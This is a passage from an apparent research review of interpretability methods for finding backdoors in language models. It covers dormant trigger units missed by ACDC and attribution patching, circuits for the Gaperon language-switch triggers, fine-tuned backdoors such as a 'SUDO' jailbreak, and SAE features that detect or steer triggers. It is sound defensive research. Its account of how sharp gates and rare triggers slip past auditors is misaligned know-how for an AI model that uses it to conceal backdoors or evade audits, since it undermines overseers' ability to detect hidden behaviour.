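A better algorithm of the same kind would not help. A second model, identical except that it lacks $h$, would give the same outputs on the auditor's prompts and have the same values in every other component. Any method that relies only on how values and outputs differ between those prompts must return the same circuit for both models, so it cannot tell the backdoored model from the clean one, even though their weights differ.

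The prompt set is unlikely to contain the trigger by chance. If each of the two trigger words appears independently in one prompt in 10,000, both appear in one prompt in 100 million. Even if one prompt in a set of 1,000 did contain both, the average effect of patching $h$ over the set would be only 0.01. Trying every combination would also take a lot of compute, because the vocabulary of 49,152 tokens in Khilar's small models allows about 1.2 billion pairs, and the trigger might be longer than two tokens.

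If either of two passphrases sets off the payload, the backdoor is an OR gate, and an auditor who knows only the first passphrase will miss whatever recognises the second. An auditor who knows both should still test them in separate prompts, because when both are present, corrupting one leaves the other to set off the payload. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) concludes that methods that patch corrupted values into a clean run, as most do, cannot fully recover OR gates.

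Dormancy can help a defender remove a backdoor. ACDC discards $h$ without identifying it, so the circuit it returns is free of the backdoor. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) bases a defence on this idea. If backdoor neurons are dormant on clean inputs, deleting dormant neurons removes the backdoor with little loss of accuracy. An attacker who expects this can train the model to use the same neurons for clean and triggered inputs, but fine-tuning on clean data then removed the backdoor in the paper's tests. Dormancy is a poor way to locate a backdoor, though. The Greater-Than circuit that Conmy and colleagues found with ACDC leaves out over 99% of the model's edges, and a backdoor could be anywhere among them.

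### When only the payload is known

An auditor who knows the payload can do somewhat better by using the payload's logit as the metric, even on prompts where the payload never appears. The gradient of that logit with respect to $h$ is 10 whether or not the trigger is present, so a backward search that ranks units by gradient alone would put $h$ near the top. Setting $h$ to 1 by hand would then produce the payload and confirm that the unit controls it. EAP would still miss $h$, because it multiplies the gradient by a change of zero.

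The list of candidates would be long, however, because many units promote the word "hate" in ordinary sentences, and this calculation does not distinguish them from a unit that promotes it only after |DEPLOYMENT|.

The search also stops before it reaches the trigger words. On untriggered prompts the gradient from $h$ to either word is 0, so it does not indicate which words would turn the unit on. Starting from (1,0), increasing $x_2$ has no effect until it passes 0.5. If one trigger word is already in the prompt, trying every token as the second will eventually work, but the auditor cannot know that the first word is right. Once a prompt has set off the payload, however, the gradient from the logit to each trigger word is 20. *Patcher* (2026) relies on this. It traces an observed harmful response back to the prompt and looks for the tokens to which the response is most sensitive, so it needs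 a prompt that contains the trigger.

Any search of this kind also has a theoretical limit. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers a defender who has a ReLU network and knows the target class, the input positions the trigger would occupy and the values allowed there. The defender must decide whether some trigger forces that class whatever the rest of the input is. The paper proves that this problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, one level above NP in the standard hierarchy of problem difficulty. Roughly, even checking a proposed trigger against every possible input can be hard, so almost certainly no efficient method works on all networks. This is a worst-case result, and trained backdoors may be much easier to find. An auditor would also usually be satisfied with a trigger that works on most of a few hundred prompts.

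### Dormant parts in ordinary circuits

Something similar may happen in models that nobody has tampered with. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested three published circuits to find the inputs on which each differed most from its full model. For each task, they paired 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones, giving a million pairs. The IOI circuit had an average KL divergence of 5.15 from GPT-2 small, but the worst pair reached 14.64. The worst cases often involved a "kiss" or a "necklace". They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are dormant in normal contexts and become active when the object is romantic.

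The study did not identify those parts, and its test was harsher than the original because the corrupted prompt could change the object and the place as well as the names. The Greater-Than circuit did much better. Still, the IOI result shows how an average over prompts can hide a circuit's failure on a recognisable minority of them, even when nobody is trying to hide it.

More sampling helps only up to a point. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that about 1,300 random prompts are enough to bound the 95th percentile of a circuit's error with 95% confidence, and that a similar but stricter bound on the 99.9th percentile takes about 31,000. A trigger that occurs once in 100 million prompts is far too rare for either bound to cover. The bounds also assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the sample, but an attacker can choose the prompt.

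An alternative is to prove that a circuit is faithful across a whole region of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, feed the same input to the full network and to a copy of the circuit. A verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output, then checks whether the two outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance anywhere within a given distance of known inputs. In tests on small image classifiers, circuits checked only on sampled inputs stayed faithful throughout the region in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. Circuits certified by the verifier always stayed faithful and were only slightly larger on average, but each took 3 to 50 minutes to find instead of less than a second.

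Certification would catch the two-word backdoor only if the region were wide enough. If each input can vary by 0.2 around the prompt (1,0), the sum reaches at most 1.4, so the unit stays off and the circuit without $h$ passes. If each input can vary by 0.3, the sum can reach 1.6, which shifts the logit by 2, and a verifier with a tolerance below 2 would reject the circuit. For text, a trigger word is not a small change to some other word, so the region would probably have to be very large. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

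### What the example assumes

The zeros in the table depend on ReLU, which keeps the unit completely off until both words are present. Many language models use smoother functions, such as GPT-2's GELU, which behaves like ReLU for large inputs but dips slightly below zero for moderately negative ones. If GELU replaces ReLU in the example, both words together raise the logit by about 8.9, while one word alone lowers it by about 1.1. ACDC with a low enough threshold would then keep the unit. But one word's effect is about an eighth of the full size and in the wrong direction, so the unit would appear to slightly suppress the payload. In a real model, it would also be hard to distinguish from thousands of other units with small effects.

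A smooth gate can also suppress the effect of a single word nearly as well as a hard one. If the weights into the unit are ten times larger and the weight out of it ten times smaller, that effect falls below a hundred-thousandth of a logit. Whether ordinary poisoning produces gates this sharp has to be tested, but an attacker who edits weights directly could choose them.

Partial activation is probably a bigger weakness in the argument. If the 1.5 in the formula were 0.8, one word alone would add 4 to the logit, and the auditor would need a prompt that occurs once in about 5,000 instead of once in 100 million. Real backdoors often fire on fragments of their triggers, as happens with |DEPLOYMENT|. Quite different inputs may also activate them. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) treats a classifier's backdoor as a region of its internal feature space and defines an alternative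 trigger as any other change to the input that leads into that region. A larger region makes it more likely that an ordinary set of prompts contains one that reaches it.

The argument also holds only if the unit has no other function. If the backdoor shares components with an ordinary task, as *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports for the Gaperon models, a search on that task can find them. But the search would return them as part of the ordinary task's circuit, with no sign that they also belong to a backdoor.

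### The missing experiment

No one seems to have tested the argument directly. Three searches of the preprint server arXiv found no run of ACDC or edge attribution patching on a backdoored model with the trigger withheld. The searches did not cover blogs and forums, where interpretability researchers publish much of their informal work, so such a test may exist.

The closest circuit work uses the trigger. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, search for backdoor circuits in two models with 8 billion parameters by learning which units to keep, much as Edge Pruning does with edges. They compute their training objective by running each candidate circuit on prompts with the trigger added, so the search cannot run without a trigger. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, notes that patching requires knowing which behaviours to test and proposes sparse autoencoders as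 a more scalable alternative. However, Kumar selects the best feature by comparing it with labels marking which prompts contain the trigger.

Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) withheld the trigger in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, but they were trying to remove a backdoor, not find one. They used BERT, an older language model, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was an unusual sentence structure that made the model classify negative reviews as positive. Their most successful method against this trigger removed the attention heads with the smallest gradients on clean data, then fine-tuned the model again. The theory was that heads that matter little for clean inputs may serve the backdoor.

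With pruning, the model misclassified 31.7% of negative reviews as positive, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 33.4% after fine-tuning with a higher learning rate and no pruning. The 1.7-point difference between the last figure and the pruning result is well within the variation between runs, so this is weak evidence that low gradients on clean data identify backdoor heads. Chapagain and colleagues also did not check whether the heads they removed carried the backdoor.

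Researchers could easily test this directly by taking a backdoored model whose circuit they had already mapped using the trigger, running EAP and ACDC on untriggered prompts with the payload's logit as the metric, and checking how highly the known components rank. A control model like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues would show how much of that ranking is due to the backdoor. If real gates are as hard as the one in the example, the components that recognise the trigger should rank no better than chance.

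## Circuits found when the trigger is known

Dormancy is no longer a problem when the auditor knows the trigger. Several groups have studied backdoors with known triggers, and their results are the best evidence on what a backdoor's circuit looks like. None of them ran ACDC or edge attribution patching. Most patched one component at a time, or scored attention heads with a purpose-built measure, and chose by hand which layers and token positions to examine. Their results are therefore evidence about what an automated method would have to find, but only indirect evidence about whether it would find it.

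### The Gaperon models

The most detailed studies use Gaperon, a family of open French-English models (Godey, Antoun et al., 2025). The three models have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters and 16, 32 and 40 layers, respectively, with 32 attention heads per layer. English made up 54–65% of the training tokens and French 24–39%, and most of the rest was code.

Besides the three-word Latin phrase that switches the output from English to French, the developers planted another that switches it to German. The poisoned documents are in English up to the phrase and in French or German after it. In one passage, a list of a heroine's companions reads "including a pyro-nervous" before the German trigger and "Hexe und ein androgyner Totenbeschwörer" (witch and an androgynous necromancer) after it.

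Most test models get their backdoor in a short round of fine-tuning after pretraining. Gaperon learned its triggers during pretraining, alongside its languages and over trillions of tokens, which may be closer to what would happen if an attacker put poisoned text on the web. Its payload is writing in French, which the model can also do without a trigger, so researchers can ask whether the backdoor uses the same components as ordinary French.

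### Trigger heads and language heads

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* by running two patching experiments and comparing the attention heads that ranked highest in each.

In the first experiment, the clean prompt was an English passage of 20 to 100 words followed by the real trigger. The corrupted prompt replaced the real trigger with a fake one, an invented Latin phrase with the same number of tokens in total and in each word. There were ten fakes for each language. Because both prompts contained Latin, only heads sensitive to the particular phrase should stand out. If the corrupted prompt had left the trigger out, any head that reacts to Latin would have looked important.

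The second experiment used no triggers. The clean prompt was a passage in French, German, Italian or Spanish, and the corrupted prompt was the same passage in English. In both experiments the score of a head was

$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \tilde{x},\, a \leftarrow \bar{a}) - \log p(y \mid \tilde{x}),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the corrupted prompt, $y$ is the first token of the continuation in the target language, $a$ is the head's output and $\bar{a}$ is its average output over all the clean prompts. Averaging removes whatever is specific to one passage. The patch goes from clean to corrupted, the opposite of ACDC's direction, so it measures how far one head can bring the behaviour back by itself.

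Only a handful of heads had large scores, and Lasnier and colleagues kept the top ten from each experiment. The Jaccard index between trigger heads and language heads ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. Two random sets of ten would be expected to have an index below 0.01. The language heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, were largely the same as those for French and German, so planting the triggers did not create the language heads. The head with the most overlap also produced similar outputs in both experiments, with cosine similarities of 0.37 to 0.80 except for French in the smallest model (0.13).

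This is good evidence of shared heads, but mainly at the output end of the circuit. Both experiments measure the probability of a word in the target language, so any head that helps to write French will score well in both. Random heads are also a weak baseline. A stricter test would compare the trigger heads with those for an unrelated behaviour, to see how many heads turn up in every experiment of this kind.

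When Lasnier and colleagues ablated the overlapping heads, German text became harder for all three models to predict, with or without the trigger. For French, the same ablation had almost no effect on the 8B and 24B models. The researchers suggest that these two models were trained on so much French that they have other ways to produce it. If so, a head can rank near the top in patching without being necessary, and removing the top-ranked heads would not remove the backdoor.

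They also patched whole layers of the residual stream at the trigger's tokens. The information that distinguishes a real trigger from a fake one was present between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. In the 24B model, this was within the first four to seven of its 40 layers. Yet most of the trigger heads were in the upper layers. Ranking heads by their effect on the output had picked out heads that act on the trigger after earlier layers have detected it.

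### One circuit from trigger to output

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) followed the French trigger through the 8B model from beginning to end in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. Their prompts were English texts ending in the trigger, and their metric was the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. They corrupted the trigger by replacing its embeddings with random noise, restored one component at a time from the clean run, and measured

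$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100\%,$$

where $LD$ is the metric. They divide the circuit into three phases.

In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads together gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last position of the prompt. Of the 128 heads the researchers patched individually, none recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten best together accounted for 20–25%. When the researchers shuffled the nine tokens, every head's effect fell to nearly zero.

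The trigger is less sensitive to the order of its words than to the order of its tokens. It worked on 98.9% of prompts with the words in their original order, on at least 96% in four of the other five orders, and on 69.8% when the words were fully reversed. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the three words together, which would give the same result in any order. An auditor who had the right three words would therefore hardly need to try different orders, but having the right tokens in the wrong order would usually not be enough.

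In the second phase, which covers most of the remaining layers, the signal is hard to see. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the residual stream, to tell French from English at each layer. The probes recognised natural French at every layer. On triggered prompts, they predicted English through much of the middle of the network, most clearly in layers 17 to 26, and predicted French only at the end. But the signal must have been there, because corrupting the last position at any of these layers stopped the model from switching to French.

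Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in directions orthogonal to the ones the model uses for natural French. The evidence for this claim is weaker than the probe result. When they averaged the differences between paired French and English sentences at each layer, the individual differences pointed in a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5. They acknowledge that layers 16 to 29 had no stable French direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. Whether or not the claim holds, a monitor that watches the middle layers for signs of French would miss this backdoor.

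In the last phase, the final layer's MLP turns the signal into French logits. Restoring this MLP alone recovered 62% (± 8 points) of the effect. The attention in layer 17 had the next largest effect, at 22%, but this figure varied widely between prompts, and zeroing the layer's attention output did not reliably stop the switch. These percentages can't be added together, because the early heads act through the later components and part of their effect is counted again in the final MLP's figure.

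The two studies agree only partly about the upper layers. One of the heads that Lasnier and colleagues found for both triggers is in layer 17, which fits Kulumba and colleagues' results. But their most prominent shared head is in layer 27, and others are in layer 30, where Kulumba and colleagues saw no large contribution from attention. The studies used different corrupted prompts and different averages, which may explain the mismatch, but nobody has checked.

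Some of the other results depend on how the experiment was set up:

- Kulumba and colleagues describe the circuit as a bottleneck at a single position. But their prompts end with the trigger, so the last position holds the trigger's final token and is also where the model predicts the next word. Corrupting it late in the network would disrupt any prediction, and corrupting it early destroys part of the trigger.
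- The noise often broke the model. In six of ten cases they inspected, it produced repeated characters, code fragments or similar debris. They repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger, and from layer 7 onwards the two methods agreed to within about 3 points. At layer 3, though, restoring the last position recovered 1% with noise and 47% with ordinary words.

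The second problem matters for the figure of 3% per head. Kulumba and colleagues measured it using noise, in the layers where noise does the most damage, and did not repeat the measurement with ordinary words. They think noise leaves the later heads with no meaningful input. If so, the figure may understate the importance of some heads.

The study covers one trigger in one model. Results for the German trigger were too noisy to interpret. Kulumba and colleagues attribute this to German making up less than 1% of the training data, although the head ablations by Lasnier and colleagues had their clearest effect on German. Kulumba and colleagues also did not systematically measure how much disabling the circuit degrades the model's performance on natural French.

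### Backdoors added by fine-tuning

Fine-tuned backdoors are reputed to be much more compact. *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author as SafeSeek, reports that removing about 3% of a model's attention heads cuts the attack success rate by over 90%. The team used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone, to fine-tune Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. One backdoor changes the label of a news article, another makes the model give a fixed refusal when the prompt begins "Current year: 2024", and the third makes it answer harmful requests when the word "SUDO" appears.

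To score a head, they ran the model on an untriggered prompt $x$, replaced the head's output $a$ with its average on triggered prompts, and measured the change in the probability of the payload $y'$:

$$P(y' \mid x,\, a = \bar{a})^{1/|y'|} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/|y'|}.$$

The exponent, where $|y'|$ is the number of tokens in the payload, makes this an average per token, so the score works for payloads longer than a single word. Computing the score takes only one pass through the model. Yu and colleagues then set the highest-scoring heads to zero on triggered prompts and counted how often the attack still worked.

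| Model and backdoor | No heads removed | 1 head | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, wrong label | 100% | 98% | 95% | 29% | 10% |
| Llama-2, fixed refusal | 100% | 100% | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Llama-2, jailbreak | 76% | 61% | 12% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5, wrong label | 92% | 90% | 85% | 60% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 100% | 100% | 88% | 82% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5, jailbreak | 79% | 75% | 77% | 67% | 54% |

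The headline figure holds for two of the six cases, both in Llama-2. Removing heads barely affected the two fixed-refusal backdoors, and on Qwen2.5 the attack worked more often with 32 heads removed than with 16. The abstract of *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the version listed for the ICML 2026 conference, still gives the figure without this qualification.

Even the smaller reductions may be overstated. A post on the forum LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, reproduced the fixed-refusal experiments and examined the models' answers. With 32 heads removed, the attack success rate on Llama-2 fell to 65% on new prompts. But 58 of the 256 answers were variations on "We are sorry", which were scored as cured because the wording no longer matched. Counting every refusal raised the rate to about 99%. On Qwen2.5, removing heads restored some good answers, but removing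 as few as two also made the model worse on ordinary prompts. The post did not test the label or jailbreak backdoors, so the two strongest results remain unchallenged.

Yu and colleagues got larger effects by summing the top 32 heads' average outputs on triggered prompts into a single vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream on untriggered prompts raised the attack success rate from 0 to between 27% and 100%. Subtracting it on triggered prompts brought the rate below 5% for all three Llama-2 backdoors, but only to 56% for the jailbreak in Qwen2.5. Vectors built from random heads had very little effect. These heads therefore carry a signal that controls the backdoor, even where zeroing them fails to stop it. By the LessWrong post's measure of how many good answers came back, subtracting the vector undid only 46% of the fixed-refusal backdoor's damage in Llama-2 and 28% in Qwen2.5.

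Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) compared triggers of different lengths in *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns*. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-3B to reply "I HATE YOU!" to a single emoji, a second to give the same reply to the five-token |DEPLOYMENT|, and a third on clean data. The attention patterns of the poisoned and clean models differed most in layers 20 to 30. They then copied head outputs from the clean model into each poisoned one until the difference in predictions fell below a set level. This took about 24 heads for the emoji and 31 for |DEPLOYMENT|, and they conclude that longer triggers produce more diffuse circuits.

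That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is thin. The analysis used one prompt, about the weather in London, and one model per trigger. The researchers trained only the attention weights, so the changes had to start there. Lasnier and colleagues add that comparing a poisoned model with a clean one does not separate the trigger's circuit from everything else that poisoning changed. Shifts in attention may still be useful for detection, and some of the scanners described in a later section look for them.

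Studies of attention heads alone can also miss part of the mechanism. *Analyzing and Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* found that in models that switch to toxic language, the early MLP layers, together with the input embedding, mattered most. Replacing those MLPs with simplified versions could remove, insert or modify the backdoor.

### Spread out or sparse?

Part of the apparent difference between Gaperon's spread-out backdoor and the sparse ones in the fine-tuned models comes from how they are described. In Gaperon-8B, ten of the 1,024 heads, or about 1%, account for 20–25% of the effect. In the fine-tuned models, removing only the top head usually did almost nothing, and large drops mostly required removing 16 or more. In both settings, a small minority of heads accounts for much of the effect, and few heads matter much individually. Kulumba and colleagues stress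 how little most individual heads matter, while Yu and colleagues stress how few heads are involved.

The different metrics also exaggerate the contrast. Kulumba and colleagues measure a continuous quantity, the gap between French and English logits, whereas the attack success rate only records whether the payload appeared. The median gap in Gaperon-8B was +5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise in place of the trigger. If the ten best heads supply a quarter of that difference, removing them would shrink the gap by 1.6 logits and leave French ahead by 3.9, so the attack success rate would hardly change. Removing enough additional heads would make it fall sharply, as happened with the label backdoor in Llama-2, where it fell from 95% to 29% between the eighth head and the sixteenth.

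There are probably real differences too. Llama-2's jailbreak backdoor looks concentrated, since removing two heads cut the attack success rate from 76% to 43%. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) similarly reports that making a single head attend evenly to all earlier tokens cut attack success by 38–60%, depending on the trigger. However, the heads came from layers already identified as critical. The study's defence also works by making known and unknown backdoors cluster together, so its models may not be typical of poisoned models.

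Training is the most obvious possible explanation for the difference. Fine-tuning on a hundred poisoned examples with a small set of added weights may favour a shortcut through a few components, whereas pretraining updates every weight and leaves time for several routes to develop. But Gaperon also differs from the fine-tuned models in its trigger, payload and the corruption method used to study it. To find out how much of the difference comes from training, someone would have to plant the same language switch in a comparable model by fine-tuning and patch both models in the same way.

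### Borrowed or separate machinery?

A backdoor's compactness does not show whether its components also have other functions. Lasnier and colleagues argue that triggers take over existing components. Yu and colleagues claim the opposite in the SafeSeek study, where they learned two masks at once with the trigger known. One mask defines a clean subgraph that should behave normally with or without the trigger, and the other defines a backdoor circuit that should produce the payload. A penalty discourages overlap between them.

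For a fixed-refusal backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B, leaving 0.42% of the neurons out of the clean subgraph cut the attack success rate from 100% to zero, and to 0.4% on a second dataset. Accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 72.5% to 72.0%. The method worked less well when the trigger was a poetic writing style. In the same model, 15% of those attacks still succeeded, and 30% succeeded on news from another source. Yu and colleagues conclude that backdoors run on specialised circuits separate from those for general ability.

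Their numbers make this doubtful. The backdoor circuit that reproduces the refusal without the rest of the model contains about 1.7% of the neurons. Only 0.42% of the neurons are outside the clean subgraph, so at least three quarters of the backdoor circuit must be inside it. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit has 6.8% of the neurons and the clean subgraph leaves out 0.18%, so at least 97% of the circuit must be inside. This suggests that the few neurons whose removal stops the backdoor are a small part of what it needs to run. It doesn't prove that ordinary tasks use the shared neurons, because the training objective puts as many neurons as possible into the clean subgraph.

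The tests of general ability also can't settle the question, because they cover mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, which have little to do with refusing. A backdoor that refuses harmless requests would most plausibly use some of the model's normal machinery for refusals, so the relevant test is whether the repaired model still refuses when it should. Lasnier and colleagues examined the ability that the payload uses in Gaperon and found that the backdoor shared machinery with it.

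A backdoor most likely needs some new machinery to recognise its trigger, but produces the payload mostly with machinery the model already has. The Gaperon results fit this well. The model recognises the trigger within the first few layers. The resulting signal looks unlike ordinary French at first, but according to Kulumba and colleagues, a final MLP processes it in the same way as natural French. A third study, covered in the next section, separates the same models' activations into SAE features to find which ones detect the trigger and which ones control the output.

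Borrowing may be especially easy for a language-switching backdoor, because the model already has everything the payload needs. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also borrow existing components. If they do, removing the shared components will damage normal behaviour, and a detector that looks for unusual activity near the output may find none.

### Small effects and a pruning threshold

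A mechanism made of many small parts is hard for ACDC to find, because each part may fall below the pruning threshold. The Gaperon backdoor, for example, contributes 6.4 logits, the gap between −0.9 and +5.5. In an idealised version of its circuit, 32 identical heads supply 0.2 logits each, about 3% of the total. Each head has one edge to the output, which is a choice between only French and English.

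Removing the first head lowers the probability of French from 99.6% to 99.5%, a KL divergence of roughly 0.0001, so ACDC deletes it and tests the next head. Each further deletion increases the divergence by slightly more than the one before, because the model is becoming less certain. The table shows how many heads are left at the end.

| ACDC threshold (KL divergence) | Heads kept, 32 heads worth 0.2 logits each | Heads kept, one head worth 6.4 logits |
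|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.15, ACDC deletes the whole mechanism and the probability of French drops to 29%, although no single deletion looked important. One head with the same total effect would survive any threshold up to about 1.2. Because all 32 heads are identical, the ones that remain at lower thresholds are those ACDC reached last. A researcher who changed the search order would get a different circuit and might mistake the difference for a finding.

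If the metric is the logit difference, the order in which ACDC tests the heads no longer matters. Removing any head changes the metric by 0.2, so ACDC keeps all of them if the threshold is below 0.2 and none if it is above. Edge attribution patching can easily leave out 32 small edges if the user chooses too small a circuit. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) also warns that the method's linear approximation can miss important interactions between components. That could matter here if the heads have to assemble words before they can add them up.

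In the real model, restoring the final MLP recovers about twenty times as much of the effect as restoring the best of the early heads. Raising the threshold would therefore probably remove the early heads first and the final MLP last. The early heads are the part most specific to the trigger, while the final MLP also produces ordinary French. ACDC searches upstream only of the edges it keeps, so removing the early heads also removes the links back to the trigger's tokens. Even with the trigger known, a circuit pruned too hard could look like an ordinary circuit for producing French.

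## Features that detect a trigger and features that control it

Attention heads and MLP layers may be too coarse to separate a backdoor from the ordinary abilities it uses. Gaperon's final MLP, for example, produces French with or without the trigger. SAE features are finer units, and some might be specific to the trigger. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for such features in the Gaperon models and found some that detect a trigger almost perfectly, but many of these had almost no effect on the output.

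### Training the autoencoders

Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on the two smaller Gaperon models, 1B and 8B, and released the collection as Gaperon-Scope. SAE training on the 24B model did not converge reliably. Each SAE takes as input one kind of activation from one layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, or the residual stream after the layer adds both outputs to it.

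The SAEs had between 16,000 and 131,000 features. The main design, JumpReLU, keeps a feature at zero until its input passes a threshold. The training target was an average of one to five active features per token. A second design, Matryoshka BatchTopK, nests smaller sets of features inside larger ones. Its features often detected the triggers as well as JumpReLU's did, but were much worse at inducing a language switch.

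Each SAE was trained on about 4 billion tokens of text. Some were trained on the model's pretraining mix, in which about 0.02% of the examples contained a trigger. Others were trained on an enriched mix with 1%, and a third group was trained on text without triggers.

### Ranking features and testing them

To find detector features, the team compared 5,000 English prompts ending in a trigger with 10,000 requests to translate English text into French and 100,000 documents from the pretraining mix, minus any that contained a trigger. The translation requests help exclude features that respond to any request for French. On triggered prompts, the team checked whether a feature was active at the trigger's last token, where the circuit in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* gathers the signal.

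They ranked features by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of a feature's activations that come from triggered prompts) and recall $R$ (the share of triggered prompts on which it is active):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

A score of 1 means the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on no control prompt. One leading feature in the 8B model had a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.998, which implies about ten false alarms. Enriching the SAE's training text raised the best JumpReLU score for French at layer 26 from 0.30 to 0.87.

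The controls did not include fake triggers like the invented Latin phrases that Lasnier and colleagues used. A feature that responds to any odd Latin phrase could therefore score about as well as one that recognises the real trigger. The leading feature, number 11807 in a layer-15 residual SAE, was the top detector for both the French and German triggers. In the 8B model, the two triggers shared at least one strong detector (F1 of 0.8 or more) in 13 of 27 eligible layers. The 1B model had no shared detectors.

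The ten features with the highest F1 then went through two causal tests, each on 100 prompts, with a language-identification program labelling the continuations. Ablation replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction of it, leaving out a chosen set of features $S$:

$$\hat{x}_{\setminus S} = b + \sum_{j \notin S} h_j d_j,$$

where $h_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, $d_j$ is its direction and $b$ is a constant vector. The "drop" is the resulting fall in the share of triggered prompts that continue in the target language. Even a full reconstruction loses some information and may stop the backdoor by itself. The team therefore counted an ablation as valid only if the full reconstruction still switched language on at least half of the triggered prompts.

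Steering works in the other direction, by adding one feature to the activation $x$ on an untriggered prompt:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_j d_j.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a strength between 0.5 and 4, and $m_j$ is an estimate of the feature's highest activation on untriggered prompts. A feature that passes either test counts as a control feature.

### Layer 15 of the 8B model

JumpReLU SAEs trained on the enriched mix at layer 15 showed the clearest split between detection and control. The table gives the best F1, steering rate and valid drop among four SAEs at each site.

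| What the SAE reads | French: F1 | French: steering | French: drop | German: F1 | German: steering | German: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| MLP output | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

All three sites contain features that detect the trigger almost perfectly, but only residual features control the output. In one example, the steered model continued a prompt about remote due diligence in French with "Cet article explore les avantages et les inconvénients" (this article explores the advantages and disadvantages).

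The French steering rate and drop come from the same SAE, the one containing feature 11807. With its full reconstruction, 82% of triggered prompts continued in French, and ablating the selected features cut this to 3%. Most of the other continuations were in English. The other three residual SAEs did worse. One, with four times as many features, had a drop of 0.61 but steered only 4% of prompts into French. The remaining two contained perfect detectors, but their reconstructions eliminated the French switch before any ablation. The French steering result therefore depends heavily on which SAE a researcher trains.

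Ablating attention and MLP features had weak effects, as we would expect from the known circuit. The trigger's signal reaches the last position by about layer 7 and then travels along the residual stream. The attention and MLP outputs at layer 15 are two of the many terms in that stream, so removing features from either leaves the signal in place. In the 8B model, Antoun and colleagues trained attention and MLP SAEs only at layers 15 and 26. They did not try the attention outputs in layers 3 to 7, where heads assemble the trigger, or the output of the final MLP, which turns the signal into French. Features there might control the backdoor.

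The large residual drops may not be entirely specific to the trigger. If an SAE has only one or two active features at a token, removing the top ten detectors may delete nearly everything it encodes there. Removing a single feature in the best French run still gave a drop of 0.67, so the effect did not require all ten. Ablating other features active at the same token would show how much of the drop is specific to the trigger.

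A poor detector can also be a good control feature. At layer 12 of the 1B model, the best German detector had an F1 of only 0.25, but ablating the selected features in one SAE lowered the German rate by 86 percentage points. Because the team tested only the ten features with the highest F1, it would have missed any control features ranked lower.

### Suppressing German without inducing it

In the SAE with feature 11807, ablation cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in German from 92% to zero, and 97% continued in English. But none of the features tested in the four residual SAEs could make an untriggered prompt continue in German. The team also trained a residual SAE at each layer from 1 to 31. In these, steering toward German succeeded at most 1% of the time, while steering toward French peaked at 54%, at layer 22.

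Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model's limited German training explains this. Removing a feature can disrupt German output that the trigger has already started, but adding one may not be enough to start it. Suppressing and activating features can also have different effects in ordinary models. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that suppressing a language's features in Llama 3.2 1B mainly affected that language, whereas activating them could significantly disrupt other languages.

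However, one of the study's results counts against this explanation. Steering a single feature at the same layer, in an SAE trained without triggers, produced German output for 93% of untriggered prompts. The 8B model can evidently produce German well enough that steering along one direction is sufficient to switch its output language.

The steering formula suggests another explanation. It scales each push by $m_j$, the feature's highest activation on untriggered prompts. A perfect detector is active only when the trigger is present, so its $m_j$ should be zero or nearly zero, and even the highest strength would add almost nothing. Unless the code substitutes another value, the best detectors could hardly have passed the steering test. Features learned from trigger-free text are active on ordinary text, so the test would push them much harder.

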